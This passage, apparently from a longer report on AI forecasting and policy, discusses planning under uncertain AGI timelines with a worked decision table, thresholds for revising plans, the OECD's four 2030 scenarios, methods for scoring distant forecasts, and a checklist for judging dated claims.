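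Danzig considers scenarios good practice but does not expect them to prevent such failures. Any small set of scenarios is ultimately arbitrary, and planners can use them to test a strategy but still have to come up with one. He recommends acting faster, so that officials need not predict as far ahead, and postponing any choice that can wait. He also favours adaptable equipment, shorter-lived products and competing designs. One military research programme showed that it could produce a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. With that ability, planners no longer need to predict which virus will appear.

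This approach suits testing AI systems, where a team that can quickly design new tests may be more useful than a fixed set of tests for the dangers people foresee today. It works less well for measures that take a long time to set up. Sarma and colleagues estimate that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes would take years of legislation and administrative work.

Suppose a government is considering three measures, with these net benefits in billions of dollars:

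| Measure | If AGI arrives in 2030 | If AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a team to test AI systems | +10 | +2 |
| Impose strict safety rules now | +40 | −20 |
| Write the rules now, but apply them only if AI passes agreed thresholds | +30 | −2 |

The testing team is worthwhile whichever date is right, because today's systems need testing too, so the government can approve it without choosing between the dates. Imposing strict rules now is worthwhile only if p, the chance of the 2030 date, satisfies 40p > 20(1 − p), which means p must be above one third. A minister who gives 2030 a 50% chance would therefore support immediate rules, and one who gives it 20% would oppose them.

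They could agree on the delayed rules, which are worth having if p is above about 6%. Immediate rules are better only if p is above about 64%. The government still needs a forecast, but the forecast can now be much less accurate.

The figures are invented, and people would dispute real ones. For example, nobody can count the research that a strict rule discourages. Sarma and colleagues warn that planners can justify almost any spending by pointing to a large enough disaster. Even the testing team might not be ready in time if AGI arrived in 2027.

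### Thresholds for changing a plan

Delayed rules work only if officials can tell when AI has passed the thresholds. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes a late date if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Officials could still argue about whether AI has passed either threshold. Redwood Research has already reported that AI can often do massive software tasks if the results are easy to verify. Some people would say this passes the software threshold, while others would wait for projects that require more judgment. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that AI leads, 26%, is below one half, but it comes from ratings by the company's own models.

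A threshold is also useless if it leaves too little time to respond. If a law takes three years to pass and AGI arrives one year after AI crosses the threshold, the law passes two years too late. Anthropic's figure rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year, so if a government waits for 50%, events may move much faster than it can legislate.

Sarma and colleagues also advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a set response. AI has passed professional exams and quickly mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. When AI reaches a threshold, people dispute what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They therefore want thresholds to prompt a new assessment. This is more flexible, but it also lets officials reassess and do nothing more easily.

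Safety measures should depend on what AI can do in tests before companies release it, and help for workers should depend on observed effects on jobs and wages. But governments would have to set up the programmes that help workers in advance, because job losses could come too quickly to build them afterwards.

### An official range for 2030

Official advice to governments already uses scenarios. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, gives a range for AI progress up to 2030, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. It draws on four scenarios in OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), which treats all of them as plausible. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarizes them:

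- Progress stalls, and AI remains unreliable.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant but still struggles to learn and to act independently.
- Progress continues rapidly, and AI does professional work with a high degree of autonomy.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at the cognitive work that they can do remotely.

A range this wide is very likely to include what happens, so a correct forecast would not show much skill. The range is more useful for testing plans. For example, an education ministry could check whether its plan for 2030 would work in all four cases or only if progress stalled.

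The experts used evidence published before December 2025. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, which makes an early stall look less likely, though one could still happen before 2030. The team behind the 2025 edition had already concluded that a yearly report was too slow and published two updates that autumn. Their Transformer article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explains that people soon see new abilities as normal, which makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving.

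### Methods for improving distant forecasts

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked 15 experts what research on AI forecasting should prioritize, and 12 of them rated the resulting list. The top priorities included how to check forecasts that have only partly come due and how to make forecasts more useful for decisions. Researchers have since worked on both problems but have tested most of their methods only on short-range questions.

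**Intermediate milestones** are events on the way to a distant stage, so people can check forecasts of them much sooner. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project showed that scoring forecasts in tournaments can identify unusually accurate forecasters. In an early success for AI forecasting, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs since 1965 in their 1995 textbook and correctly predicted that one would overtake the world champion in 1997, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

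The chess forecast drew on 30 years of data about a single rating and extended only two years ahead. Nobody has shown that skill at such questions carries over to distant ones, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy showed no link to beliefs about the risk by 2100. Sarma and colleagues consider how much weight to give a good short-range record an open problem.

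**Conditional trees** connect a distant question to earlier events that would change the answer. Forecasters estimate the chance of each event, and the chance of the distant outcome with and without it. Hickman gives an example of what could be one branch. A sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and a worried forecaster puts it at 10%. The earlier event is a cyberattack, carried out with AI, that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried forecaster gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

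The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe after it already make the total risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the total the sceptic started with. The worried forecaster's numbers are consistent if the risk without an attack is 9.2%. A tree can help forecasters find such mistakes and decide which events to watch for, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Researchers could soon score the two forecasts of the attack, but they would have to wait much longer to score the forecasts of catastrophe and could never score the estimates for a branch that did not happen.

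**Reciprocal scoring** rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. The 2022 tournament used it for its questions about 2100. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it worked as well as ordinary scoring in tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. They point out that the method assumes forecasters get closer to the truth by working harder, and have no better way to predict others' answers than to look for the truth themselves. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI catastrophe, because there is little evidence to find and forecasters can copy the published medians of the previous tournament.

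In an **adversarial collaboration**, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI risk, and much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview, according to Hickman, who used to work there. Few people had changed their minds in the institute's earlier tournament, although it paid participants for persuading others. Adversarial collaboration has helped explain the disagreement, but nobody can yet test whether it makes forecasts for 2100 more accurate.

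None of these methods can fix a question that is too vague to answer. Open Philanthropy describes a remedy that is often expensive, which is to have a person decide at the end whether the forecast came true. The 2022 tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists is similar. It will have a clear answer, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the progress of AI.

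### A checklist for dated claims

A reader who comes across a claim such as "superintelligence by 2035" can ask:

1. What exactly has to happen by that date, and who could check it?
2. Does the claim concern what AI can do, how widely people use it, or how it changes society?
3. Is the date a median, an early possibility or part of a story? What are the forecaster's 10% and 90% dates?
4. When did the forecaster make the claim, and what has happened since?
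5. Does it assume that nothing slows development, such as new laws or a shortage of chips?
6. Which steps rest on measurements, and which on guesses about systems that do not exist yet?
7. Has anyone scored this forecaster's earlier predictions, and were they about similar subjects and equally distant dates?
8. What could happen in the next two years that would make the forecaster change the date?
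9. Would the reader decide differently if the right date were 20 years later?
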